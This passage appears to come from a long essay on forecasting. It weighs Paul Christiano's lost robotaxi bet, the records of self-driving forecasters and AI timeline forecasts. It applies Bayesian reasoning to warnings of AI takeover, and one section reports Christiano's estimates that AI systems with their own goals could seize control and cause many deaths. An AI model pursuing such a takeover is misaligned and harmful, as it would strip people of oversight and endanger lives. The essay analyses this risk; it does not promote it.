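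| Cities where anyone could hail a Waymo | Open to all by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Phoenix, San Francisco | April 2026 | 6 |
| Nashville | June 29, 2026 | 7 |
| Dallas | August 4, 2026 | 8 |
| Houston | August 21, 2026 | 9 |
| San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | October 14, 2026 | 12 |

If waiting lists are excluded, Waymo alone reached its tenth top-50 city on October 14, 2026, nine months after Christiano's median. Tampa is close to fiftieth place in population, but San Antonio and San Diego are enough to reach ten without it. If waiting lists count, Waymo reached ten in the first half of 2026. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, put the total at 14 cities after the three openings in September, which implies 11 before them. One of those 11 seems to have been Orlando, which is too small for the top 50, so exactly ten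 remain.

A forecast is good if the event happens only a few months after the median date. Christiano would also have won the new bet, with almost two years to spare. But he still leaned towards optimism. Almost three years after the post, he commented that at least a few cities probably still had waiting lists, and guessed that the mark would be reached slightly before the three years were up. At the end of July, only seven cities were open to everyone.

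Some of the original bets set a harder condition, that the service could handle more than half of the commutes in each city. The share it can handle is the share of days when the weather lets the cars run, multiplied by the share of commutes that start and end inside the service area. Christiano's median for ten cities meeting that condition was three and a half years, or January 2027, and he recently expected it to happen sooner. That looks doubtful, because Waymo's service area in Nashville is 60 square miles, roughly an eighth of the city's land, although it includes downtown.

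In 2016, Christiano forecast a little over seven years for something that took ten and a half. He was too early by about half the length of his forecast, which is a real error in the direction sceptics complain about, but a much smaller one than his losing the bet suggests.

### How much one lost bet should count

Christiano concludes that people should trust sceptical priors more, meaning the doubts they start with before looking at the details of a case. But he calls this a small update, because someone who gives an event even odds has already said that it may well not happen.

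Suppose a listener is torn between two views of Christiano. He may be well calibrated, so that the things he calls 60 percent likely happen 60 percent of the time. Or he may be a habitual optimist, and those things happen only 30 percent of the time. A calibrated Christiano would lose the bet 40 percent of the time and an optimistic one 70 percent of the time. If the listener starts out thinking the two views equally likely, the chance that Christiano is an optimist after he loses is:

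(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

The listener should move from 50 to 64 percent. If Christiano had said 99 percent, the same calculation would move the listener to nearly 99 percent. So a missed "next year for sure" from Elon Musk should reduce trust in him far more than a missed 60 percent forecast should reduce trust in Christiano. Christiano lost a dozen bets, but the number doesn't matter much because they were all about nearly the same event.

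Many separate misses in the same direction would deserve more weight. Christiano says he has made quite a lot of AI predictions and has been too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. He also thinks his overall record is good, but tells readers not to believe him about that, and they are right not to until someone has scored his predictions.

### What is special about driving

Some of Christiano's other lessons concern what caused the delay. Like Andrej Karpathy, he sees a big gap between a good demonstration and a reliable product, and he expects the same gap throughout machine learning. He says he underestimated it with cars and made similar mistakes about machine learning before he worked in the field.

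Christiano and Karpathy disagree about how much the delay in self-driving should shape expectations for other uses of AI. Christiano thinks that people who expect reliability to hold back every use of AI are generalizing too much from one example. Even for humans, driving is known as a job that depends on vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the most important thing is to avoid a mistake in the rare hard one. A driver has to make a long series of quick judgements with no chance to check them, whereas a software engineer can write tests, reread the code and think again. He adds that when exceptional moments matter in other jobs, it is more often because they offer an opportunity than because a mistake would be disastrous.

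This argument is good for most office work but weaker for the production code that Karpathy worried about. Christiano claims, however, that such work is unusual and that AI can change the economy a great deal without doing it.

Christiano also rejects the idea that driving is an easy problem, which machines should solve many years before they can do an engineer's job. He cites Moravec's paradox and thinks driving could be at least as hard for a machine as science or engineering. He denies inventing this point to excuse his loss. The belief that perception is easy and science is hard was fairly common in the mid-twentieth century, he writes, but had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

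A commenter under the post suggested that model size was another difference. Developers can often improve a neural network just by making it bigger. A company that runs a chatbot in a data centre can do this much more easily than a carmaker, which has to fit the network onto a chip in the car. The commenter estimated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, so ten hours of driving would take 0.36 kilowatt-hours from a battery that held about 55, or two thirds of one percent of the car's range. A network ten times bigger would use more than 6 percent, and one a hundred times bigger would use about two thirds of the battery. The commenter called this napkin maths and said that chip prices might be the tighter limit. If the estimate is even roughly right, carmakers could not use the method that has improved language models most.

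Another commenter was less willing to treat driving as special. The commenter wrote that engineers often see that a technology is about to overcome the main obstacle to some use, then discover many smaller ones. That could happen with AI in almost any field, which is a reason to expect delays but doesn't indicate how long they would be.

### From ten cities to transformative AI

In the same post Christiano gave a 30 percent chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thought such systems would be enough to end life as we know it, for better or worse. His probability for transformative AI within ten years was about the same as the one he wished he had given for robotaxis within seven years. He had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI and hundreds forecasting it.

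Christiano also thought that insiders' opinions differed between the two cases. The people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had thought that even 30 percent was too high, while the researchers he most respected among those working towards human-level AI thought that his 30 percent was too low.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Extra hours don't help a forecaster whose basic model is wrong or biased, as one commenter objected. The researchers Christiano respects most are presumably, in part, those whose judgement resembles his own, and people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. Still, the extra hours make it less likely that he has overlooked an obstacle that everyone in the field knows about, which is roughly what he thinks went wrong with cars.

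### The warning of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, adds that he saw meaningful risks even in the next six to twelve months. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, as humans are now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

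He found it hard to put a number on "high risk". He thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments would slow things down. A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down.

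This is a very large change from 2023. A 30 percent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 3.5 percent a year. One chance in three is nearly ten times that, and it is for a more powerful kind of machine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he stressed that he was speaking for himself.

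A sceptic can fairly object that Christiano is again forecasting something big soon, and that he was too early last time. The best way to take this objection seriously is to apply his own correction to his new numbers. He now thinks his 60 percent forecast should have been about 35 percent, which means multiplying it by 0.58. The same cut lowers his 10 percent risk of takeover within a year to about 6 percent, and his 50 percent estimate to 29 percent. The cut is probably too harsh, since it comes from a subject he had studied for a couple of days, but even the reduced numbers are frightening. To justify reassurance, a sceptic would have to show that his reasoning about AI is wrong, which can't be shown from his record on robotaxis.

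### A missed date and a 10 percent risk

Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, and he was wrong. Christiano's 10 percent is a different kind of statement because it implies a 90 percent chance that no takeover happens in the coming year. If people are still in charge in November 2027, the outcome he considered more likely will have happened.

The quiet year would still be evidence, but very little. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent gave a quiet year a 90 percent chance, and someone who put it at 1 percent gave it a 99 percent chance. A listener who started out evenly split between the two estimates should now give the lower one a 52 percent chance of being the better one.

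Headlines tend to erase the distinction between a probability estimate and a firm prediction. According to Wells's subheading, a top researcher says AI "will probably kill most of us". That is much stronger than Christiano's estimate of an even chance of a takeover in which many deaths are reasonably likely. Readers who remember the subheading will believe in 2029 that Christiano made a prediction and got it wrong.

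Whether to act on a warning depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Suppose engineers tell a town that its dam has a 10 percent chance of failing in the next decade. A failure would do $2 billion of damage, and a repair would cost $40 million and halve the risk.

- Without the repair, the expected loss is 0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million.
- With the repair, it is 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million, plus the $40 million for the work, or $140 million in all.

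The town should pay, although nine times out of ten the dam would have held anyway and some residents will call the money wasted. More generally, if p is the probability of the harm, L the loss, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes and C its cost, the precaution is worth taking when:

p > C / (r × L)

For the dam, this threshold is 40 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 4 percent. Suppose the same engineers once missed the year they had announced for opening a new bridge, so a cautious resident halves their estimate of the dam's risk to 5 percent. The repair is still worth the money. The old mistake changes the decision only if it pushes the estimate below the threshold. A discount of about half often won't do that, and the history of driverless cars seems to justify a smaller one.

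With AI, the hard part is estimating how much a precaution would help and how much harm it might do. Christiano wants the leading companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. No one has a reliable estimate of how much this pause would reduce the risk of a takeover. It would delay any benefits of better systems, and it could increase the danger if less careful developers used the time to catch up. These are stronger objections to his proposal than the missed robotaxi timelines.

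The formula is also open to abuse, because imagining a terrible enough disaster makes L so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify any sacrifice. A warning that puts the chance at 10 percent doesn't rely on this, but the person giving it still has to explain why the figure is 10 percent and not a thousandth of that.

### Can such a warning ever be wrong?

Critics object that a forecaster who gives a disaster a 10 percent chance can claim to have been right whether or not it happens. This is a serious complaint, and for a single warning it is nearly true. A warning of "high risk" is worse, because nobody can score it without a number.

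However, a collection of such warnings can prove inaccurate. If forecasters issue 100 separate warnings at 10 percent each, about ten of the harms should occur. If none do, the forecasters almost certainly exaggerated, because the chance of that happening with accurate warnings is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. Even 29 warnings without any harm would be suspicious, since accurate forecasters would have such a run less than 5 percent of the time.

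The calculation assumes that the harms are independent of each other, so a hundred researchers who all warn of a takeover in 2027 count as one warning. People may also prevent a harm because they heeded the warning, in which case its absence doesn't count against the forecaster. And if the worst AI warnings came true, there might be no one alive to score them. The practical solution is to score the same people on smaller questions that can be settled sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given month. Christiano has made one such forecast, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

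Christiano's 50 percent estimate is more informative than his 10 percent estimate, provided that its condition holds. If developers do go as fast as they can until November 2029, the absence of a takeover would be about twice as likely with a risk close to zero as with a risk of 50 percent. A habitual optimist was 1.75 times as likely as a calibrated forecaster to lose the robotaxi bet, so three such years without a takeover would count against Christiano slightly more than the bet does.

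## Whose forecasts failed, and what that says about other forecasters

Sceptics and Paul Christiano disagree about who got driverless cars wrong. Sceptics say that well-informed people in general misjudged the date, so well-informed people may be misjudging AI now. Christiano recalls that nearly everyone he talked to in 2016 thought his even odds were too optimistic, and the only wild optimism he can find is in company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. If he is right, the failure is mainly a reason to distrust people with a product to sell, and it counts little against AI researchers who weren't selling cars.

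### Who named the dates

Of the ten missed deadlines listed earlier, nine came from people who were building or selling cars or rides, and one came from a news site. The 20 failures on Rodney Brooks's list are all predictions by executives. Such lists exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because anyone who compiles failed predictions looks for famous names. But it is easy to find other sellers who made such predictions. According to Quartz (2019), Carlos Ghosn, who ran Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi, promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2019), in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, track how the dates slipped. Nissan moved its target from 2020 to 2022. BMW said in July 2016 that it would produce fully automated cars by 2021, but the model it presented two years later for that year had a steering wheel that "retracts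 slightly".

Companies with something to sell did not always predict early dates. In about 2014 Dan Flores of GM told Traffic Technology Today that the industry would be closer to a fully automated car by 2034 but would probably need a little longer. Four years later, GM promised a car with no steering wheel for 2019. Fortune reported in October 2015 that most car executives still thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away, which was not far wrong for a car that a person can buy. In 2018 the chip designer Arm, which wanted carmakers as customers, said that production of fully autonomous cars for consumers might not start until 2027, according to Brown, in *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*. Even some investors thought Musk's dates were absurd. When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks predicted zero, and Kai-Fu Lee, an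 AI enthusiast with large investments in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat all million if they appeared.

Journalists mostly passed on other people's dates and tended to pick the early ones. Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found an automated-driving research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, described this in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like* in June 2016. He wrote that marketers worded their publicity so that readers could take it to mean almost any amount of automation, and that reporters preferred the most optimistic reading because it was more exciting. Shladover himself used to say that Level 5, the car that can drive anywhere, would not be feasible until after 2040, and people began quoting him as saying that it would arrive in 2040.

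Steven Underwood, who surveyed engineers for the University of Michigan-Dearborn, had a similar experience. His panel expected self-driving taxis in about 2030. One article in the trade magazine WardsAuto reported that date, but another opened by saying that the era of automated vehicles would begin in 2020. Both were fair accounts, because the panel had given different dates for different vehicles. The university's press release, *The road ahead* (2014), led with the features due within five years and left out the taxis. The Drive's *How Long, Really, Until Self-Driving Cars Hit the Streets?* was more skeptical, comparing the carmakers' zeal to that of Virgin Galactic, which had promised for many years to launch space tourists and had not yet launched any.

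Consultancies' forecasts varied, and McKinsey's cautious 2017 forecast was roughly right. Officials seldom named their own dates, but some planned around the companies' dates. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite the transport researchers Parkhurst and Lyons, who complained in 2018 that the economic promises had "seduced some policymakers".

### What engineers and researchers expected

The best record of engineers' opinions from before the boom is Underwood, in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He recruited 20 experts in robotics, cars and transport engineering and questioned them by the Delphi method, in which each person answers anonymously, sees a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise. After three rounds he put the same questions to 217 people at a symposium on automated vehicles in July 2014. They gave these dates for each system to reach the American market:

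| System | Panel's median | Middle half of the panel | Symposium's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shuttle in a pedestrian zone | 2016 | 2015–2017 | 2018 |
| Freeway driving, with the driver as backup | 2018 | 2017–2019 | 2019 |
| Freeway driving, with no backup needed | 2019 | 2018–2022 | 2020 |
| Truck convoys with drivers aboard | 2020 | 2019–2022 | 2020 |
| Door-to-door driving in some areas, with a person in the driver's seat but no backup needed | 2025 | 2024–2028 | 2025 |
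| Driverless taxi for city and country roads | 2030 | 2025–2035 | 2030 |

The people at the symposium saw the panel's medians before they answered, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Most of the panelists came from the car industry and had some commercial interest in the technology, but they answered anonymously, and no share price depended on their answers.

These answers support Christiano's claim about expert doubts, at least for his bet on ten cities by July 2023. About three quarters of Underwood's panel expected even the door-to-door car, which still has someone in the driver's seat, to arrive in 2024 or later.

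But the panel was too optimistic about simpler things. It expected cars that could handle a freeway with the driver as backup by 2018. Honda's Level 3 car, which comes closest, went on sale in Japan in 2021 and was meant for traffic jams. The engineers were forecasting only four years ahead, about a feature that several of their own companies were developing, and they were still about three years too early. They also expected the driverless taxi to come last, but a limited version came well before most of the rest because a taxi company can keep its cars in an easy suburb.

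Shladover's forecasts have held up better. In 2016 he wrote that nobody expected Level 5 by 2020, that Level 4 would appear within a decade, and that Level 5 would take until about 2075. Level 4 did appear within the decade, but not in the places he had mainly expected, which were freeways, parking garages and areas without fast traffic. That October, the blogger Strether (2016) contrasted him with the executives, including Travis Kalanick of Uber, who had said, "What I know is that I can't be wrong." Shladover was telling both adult audiences and students not to expect a Level 5 car in their lifetimes.

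Transport professionals in London were even more doubtful. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 3,500 of them in which 10 percent expected Level 4 vehicles to be commonplace on British roads by 2030, and 30 percent thought they never would be.

AI researchers' views matter most for AI warnings, and one survey of them covered driving. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected answers from 352 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 82 percent worked in universities. On average they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2027 a machine could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person. That is seven years later than the date in the headlines, and 2027 hasn't quite arrived. The number of such trucks in use won't be enough to settle the forecast, because the question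 was when such a machine could be built.

The researchers agreed surprisingly closely about trucks. Those who took their first degree in Asia put the date 10.2 years away, and those who took it in North America put it 10.6 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the same two groups' answers were 44 years apart. Researchers seem to have shared some knowledge about driving that they didn't have about AI in general. This makes their truck forecast more impressive, but it also means we could infer less about their other dates from a good result on trucks.

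The general public was more optimistic than any of these specialists. Between 2014 and January 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues used an online work platform to ask 18,970 people in 128 countries when most cars in their country would be able to drive fully automatically. The median answer was 2030. In the 2014 to 2016 surveys, 15 to 22 percent named 2020, but by 2018 only 3 to 5 percent did. When 38 staff and students at a Dutch technical university answered the same question in 2017, their median was 2040. People who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier dates than people who had not, as one would expect if publicity was feeding the optimism.

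In AI, too, non-experts have predicted earlier dates than experts. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, according to Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) puts the non-experts' median at 2039.

### Forecasters who kept score

Metaculus is a website where volunteers give probabilities on questions with set resolution criteria. On the last day of 2015, zavaindar (2015) posted one of the site's earliest driving questions, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, and the 198 users who answered settled on 35 percent. Users gave 18 percent on Metaculus' *Will Tesla roll out the fully autonomous autopilot feature before 2021?* In May 2021, tdevassal (2021) asked about the end of that year in *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability*,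 and users gave 1 percent.

None of the three things happened. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see that result about 53 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.82 × 0.99). This record therefore doesn't count against the crowd, although its 35 percent forecast now looks high.

The crowd did much worse on trucks. Anthony (2017), in *When will the first driverless cargo truck make a cross-USA trip?*, collected forecasts until June 2018, with a median of June 2020. The question resolved at January 1, 2025, more than four and a half years later. These forecasters were hobbyists who weren't selling trucks, but they made the same kind of mistake as the executives.

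### An engineer who was also a seller

Chris Urmson is hard to put in any one group. He ran Google's car project, then co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles. In March 2018, according to an interview that one of Brooks's readers quoted, he said that Aurora's partners wanted a date of 2020 or 2021 and that this would mean tens of thousands of vehicles. About a year later, in The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he forecast a phase-in over 30 to 50 years, which Brooks and his readers argued over. He was more specific in June 2019, when he told Slate that there would be a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and that Americans would see them in a handful of cities within five to ten years. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes that interview.

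Urmson's 2019 forecast was good, as Waymo's present fleet shows. He had the same job in 2018 and 2019 and probably knew much the same things, but in 2018 he was passing on his partners' hopes, while in 2019 he was describing how a technology spreads. A listener who judged forecasts only by who made them would give the two statements equal weight.

Christiano is right that most engineers and researchers doubted that driverless taxis would be in many cities by 2023. But he gives too little weight to optimism outside his own circle, since some people who believed the companies' dates had no financial reason to. The sceptics are also partly right that informed people misjudged the technology, but the people selling it made the largest errors.

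### Why announced dates run early

Predicting an early date helps a company immediately. A start-up has to persuade investors before its money runs out, and few investors want to wait 30 years. Good engineers prefer to join a project that seems about to succeed. Shareholders reward a carmaker that seems likely to have a place in the next industry. One of Brooks's readers defended Musk on roughly these grounds, suggesting that he knew his dates were too optimistic and gave them to hold off short-term traders.

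The consequences of a missed forecast come later and often fall on someone else. Mark Fields headed Ford when it promised a driverless car for 2021. His successor, Jim Hackett, acknowledged that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", as Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* reports.

Rivals' announcements make this worse. If Google seems to be five years from a product and Ford says it needs fifteen, Ford looks about to lose. In late 2015 most car executives were still saying that self-driving cars were a decade or more away. Then, between July and October 2016, BMW, Ford, Lyft and Musk all announced much earlier dates.

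A more innocent explanation for that run of dates is that the technology was improving fast. Wharton's *2016 Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* attracted 1,530 forecasters and included four questions about autonomous vehicles. Three resolved in ways that suggested rapid progress. The fourth was whether Google would announce public testing before 2017, and Google missed that deadline by less than four months. Both explanations are probably true. Executives had reason to revise their dates because the progress was real, but competition also gave them a reason to revise too far.

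People also run late on projects when they have nobody to impress. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. People estimating how long a job will take tend to add up the steps they plan, without asking how long similar jobs took, so they leave out problems they haven't foreseen. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students finishing a thesis expected to need 34 days on average and took 55.

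The remedy is to look at comparable cases first. Bazilinskyy and colleagues do this with electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control of a skidding car. It is far simpler than a self-driving system, yet after reaching the market in 1995 it took 20 years to get into most registered cars in the United States. Anyone who knew that in 2014 would have doubted that most cars could drive themselves by 2030, however good the demonstrations were.

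The public also hears from an unusually optimistic group, even when its members are honest, because people who expect a technology to arrive soon are more likely to start companies, take jobs in the field and give interviews about it.

### What people who warn about AI stand to gain

The head of an AI laboratory has most of the same reasons as a carmaker to predict an early date. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three continued to sell AI. Critics suspect that such warnings also serve as advertising, because saying that a product could cause extinction implies that it is powerful. Rules meant to contain the danger might also hurt small competitors more than large ones.

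Other people have given up jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares, but his decision is still very hard to explain as salesmanship.

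A sacrifice is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people miss dates too, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee did when he believed Waymo's plan for 62,000 minivans. People who warn about AI without selling a product can also have incentives, though less direct ones. Alarming forecasts bring attention, and safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is large. Someone who has given up a career over a belief may also find that belief painful to abandon. And people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to spend their lives talking about one, a selection effect much like the one among self-driving car enthusiasts.

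The comparison with driverless cars gives more reason to distrust AI laboratories' dates than to distrust their warnings of danger. When a laboratory head says that powerful AI is two years away, the claim helps raise money, so a listener should treat it much like a carmaker's promise. Saying that the product might kill people is riskier for the business, because it frightens customers and invites regulation. Carmakers didn't raise money by warning that their cars might hit people.

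### How far distrust should spread

Suppose that Ruth says she is 90 percent sure a product will be on sale by December. A listener who knows little about her gives even odds to two possibilities. She may be calibrated, in which case her 90 percent calls miss 10 percent of the time, or overconfident, in which case they miss 60 percent of the time. December passes and there is no product. The chance that she is calibrated is now:

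(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.143

A single confident miss takes her from 50 percent to 14. If she misses again, on something unrelated, she falls below 3 percent.

Omar is another forecaster, and the listener also gives him even odds of being calibrated. Ruth's miss is evidence about Omar only to the extent that the same thing would lead them both astray, such as a shared employer, a shared method or the same misleading demonstration. Say there is a 20 percent chance that Omar's judgement has the same quality as Ruth's, good or bad, and an 80 percent chance that the two are unrelated. The chance that Omar is calibrated becomes:

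0.2 × 0.143 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.429

He has dropped from 50 percent to 43, while Ruth has dropped to 14.

Now Omar warns of a 10 percent risk of disaster. If he is overconfident, he should have said 4 percent. Before Ruth's miss, the listener would have averaged the two figures and put the risk at 7 percent. Afterwards the listener gives Omar's figure a little less weight:

0.429 × 10% + 0.571 × 4% ≈ 6.6%

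If the warning had come from Ruth herself, the result would be 0.143 × 10% + 0.857 × 4%, or about 4.9 percent. The fall depends on how likely Omar is to share Ruth's fault:

| Chance that Omar's judgement matches Ruth's | Chance that Omar is calibrated | Listener's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 43% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 32% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 14% | 4.9% |

A sceptic can dispute several of these numbers. The 20 percent is a guess, and Andrej Karpathy's account of demonstrations and reliability is a reason to raise it, since anyone can be fooled by a good demonstration. But even at 50 percent, the estimate is still 5.9 percent. The estimate depends more on the assumption that an overconfident Omar should have said 4 percent. If he should have said 0.1 percent, the listener starts at about 5 percent, and Ruth's missed forecast lowers that to 4.3 percent if the warning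 is Omar's, or to 1.5 percent if it is hers. However, a sceptic who thinks the true figure is 0.1 percent would need to support it with an argument about AI, because the history of robotaxis doesn't support it.

The sceptic can also point out that Ruth was one of dozens of executives whose forecasts failed. That is evidence about executives as a group, so a listener who hears a warning from another executive should start well below even odds. If the listener starts at 20 percent instead of 50, a 10 percent warning should count as 5.2 percent before the listener considers the warner's own record. This discount is fair for someone who is selling AI but harder to justify for an academic, because the academics didn't make the same mistake.

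Musk is the clearest real example of Ruth. He has been warning about AI since at least 2014, when he called it probably humanity's biggest existential threat, but he has confidently predicted so many dates that proved wrong that his own numbers should carry almost no weight. Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists counts against Hinton. But both men's errors are weak evidence about the reliability of the 352 researchers who gave even odds that machines would be able to drive trucks by 2027. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked them what would follow if machines outperformed people at every task. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

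## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since

If the mistake about driverless cars were typical of AI, most forecasts made since then should also have predicted progress too early. Some of the best-known ones did, but a set of questions written in advance and put to many forecasters is a better test than a list of failures. Several such sets now have answers, and on questions about software, forecasters usually underestimated progress.

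### Dates that came too early

Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outdo radiologists within ten years at most. That deadline passed this year, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Their continued employment doesn't quite settle whether he was right, because a program could read scans more accurately than a doctor while the hospital still needed the doctor for other work. When he made the prediction, Hinton didn't specify which scans he meant or who would judge.

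Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a much shorter timeline in March 2025. He thought that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code," and that in twelve months "we may be" in one where AI wrote essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction as 90 percent of all the code produced, and a photo caption in the same article dropped the "may" from the second.

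Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expects very fast AI progress, but its review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found only that AI was "helping a bunch with coding" in 2025. The review also cites a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when METR let them use early-2025 AI tools. If Amodei meant new code at Anthropic, only the company could check. His twelve-month claim can't strictly be proved wrong, because he said "may".

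Amodei later told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". That margin is good for a forecast made a decade ahead, but it makes a deadline of three to six months almost meaningless.

Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By then AI was better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but nobody had built a machine that matched the best human at everything. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives his more recent date for AGI as the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. Sam Altman was more careful in January 2025, when he wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, while general assistants that book trips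 and order food struggled to find users. Whether Altman's forecast was right depends on which of these counts as joining the workforce.

### How the dates behind *AI 2027* moved

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a month-by-month story in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took the title as a deadline. For the group, 2027 was the most likely single year, but its members put so much probability on later years that their medians were further off. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

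| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2018 entry is reconstructed from a probability Kokotajlo entered on Metaculus. In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by more than two years and Lifland's by about four. This looked like a carmaker postponing its driverless car, and newspapers treated it that way. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

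The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 both men had reversed direction and moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The larger change came on November 10, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent.

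All of them now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and the evidence behind them is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

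They have also scored the scenario itself, estimating in February 2026 that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of its pace, although the mean across individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84. They had expected AI to score 85 percent on a set of real programming problems by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, and they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

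These are self-assessments, and the results depend a good deal on which average is used. Even so, by these assessments *AI 2027* predicted progress too early. In February it looked about as premature as Paul Christiano's bet on robotaxis. Robotaxis reached ten cities at about 69 percent of the pace he had forecast. The November estimate instead puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario, but it covers only one measure at one company.

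An outside sceptic has had a similar experience. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly falsify Anthropic's official forecast by the middle of that year. It also suggested that AI might be making research engineering around twice as fast in early 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic had already gained more than that by the autumn of 2026, because doubling engineers' speed speeds up research as a whole by much less. The sceptic may yet be right about AGI but seems to have been too cautious about the steps towards it.

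### Questions written down in advance

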